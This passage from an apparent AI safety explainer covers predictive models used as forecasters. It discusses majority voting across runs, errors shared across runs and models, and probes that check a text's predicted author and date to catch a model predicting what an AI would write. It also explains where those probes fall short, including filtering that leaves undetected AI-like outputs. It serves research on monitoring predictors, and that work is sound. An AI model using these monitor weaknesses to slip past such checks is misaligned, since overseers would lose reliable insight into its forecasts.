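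Taking the answer that most runs agree on can reduce occasional errors. If each of five runs independently has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer, the chance that at least three do so is 0.9%. But voting increases the risk when each run is more likely than not to give a harmful answer. If that chance is 60% per run, the chance of a harmful majority is 68%. Voting also doesn't correct an error that every run shares.

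Shared errors seem common. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions the same way in all five runs, so averaging its answers did little to improve coherence. Averaging ten runs helped Yuan and colleagues' forecaster more, improving its Brier score by 6.6% and reducing violations by 42% to 53%. The forecaster could search for news, which may have helped by giving different runs different evidence.

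Different models are less likely to make all the same mistakes, particularly if their developers used different data and training methods. The newspaper could compare its current predictor with one trained on less text about AI. If only the current model changes its forecast when told that people will read it, its knowledge about AI forecasters may be the cause. But the other model may also know less about banks or be worse at predicting how customers react. Agreement does not prove safety either, because two capable predictors may both expect a published warning to start a run and both choose 94.1%.

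### Asking where a text comes from

A developer who has labelled the training documents by source, date and type of author can also use the labels to check what kind of document a predictor is predicting. The model might put the chance that a bank report has an AI author at 2% after the opening and at 60% after writing three more paragraphs. Even if the forecast looked normal, the increase would suggest that the model had begun to predict what an AI would write.

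Hubinger and colleagues propose several experiments with this probe. Developers could label known AI text in the training data and test whether the model uses the same label when predicting another AI. They could measure how the probability of an AI author changes as the model reasons for longer. They could also show it expert and amateur attempts at a task and compare how often it attributes each to an AI. If expert work alone raises the probability, the model may be reacting to quality, as in the earlier example of an exceptionally strong chess game.

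Date labels can reveal other misunderstandings. If the newspaper wants a forecast for 2026 but the model predicts that the report dates from 1931, its forecast may describe how customers behaved during the Depression. Comparing the predicted date with the date in the prompt could reveal this mistake even when the forecast looks plausible.

The labels are predictions about documents, not direct reports of what the model believes about itself. A model may label a bank report as human-written because most bank reports are, even if it has information that an AI is producing this one. Post-training could change which labels the model predicts without changing how it forecasts. If a developer discards every answer with an AI label, the remaining answers will include the AI-like ones that the probe missed. A low probability of an AI author therefore becomes less reassuring as the developer discards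 more answers.
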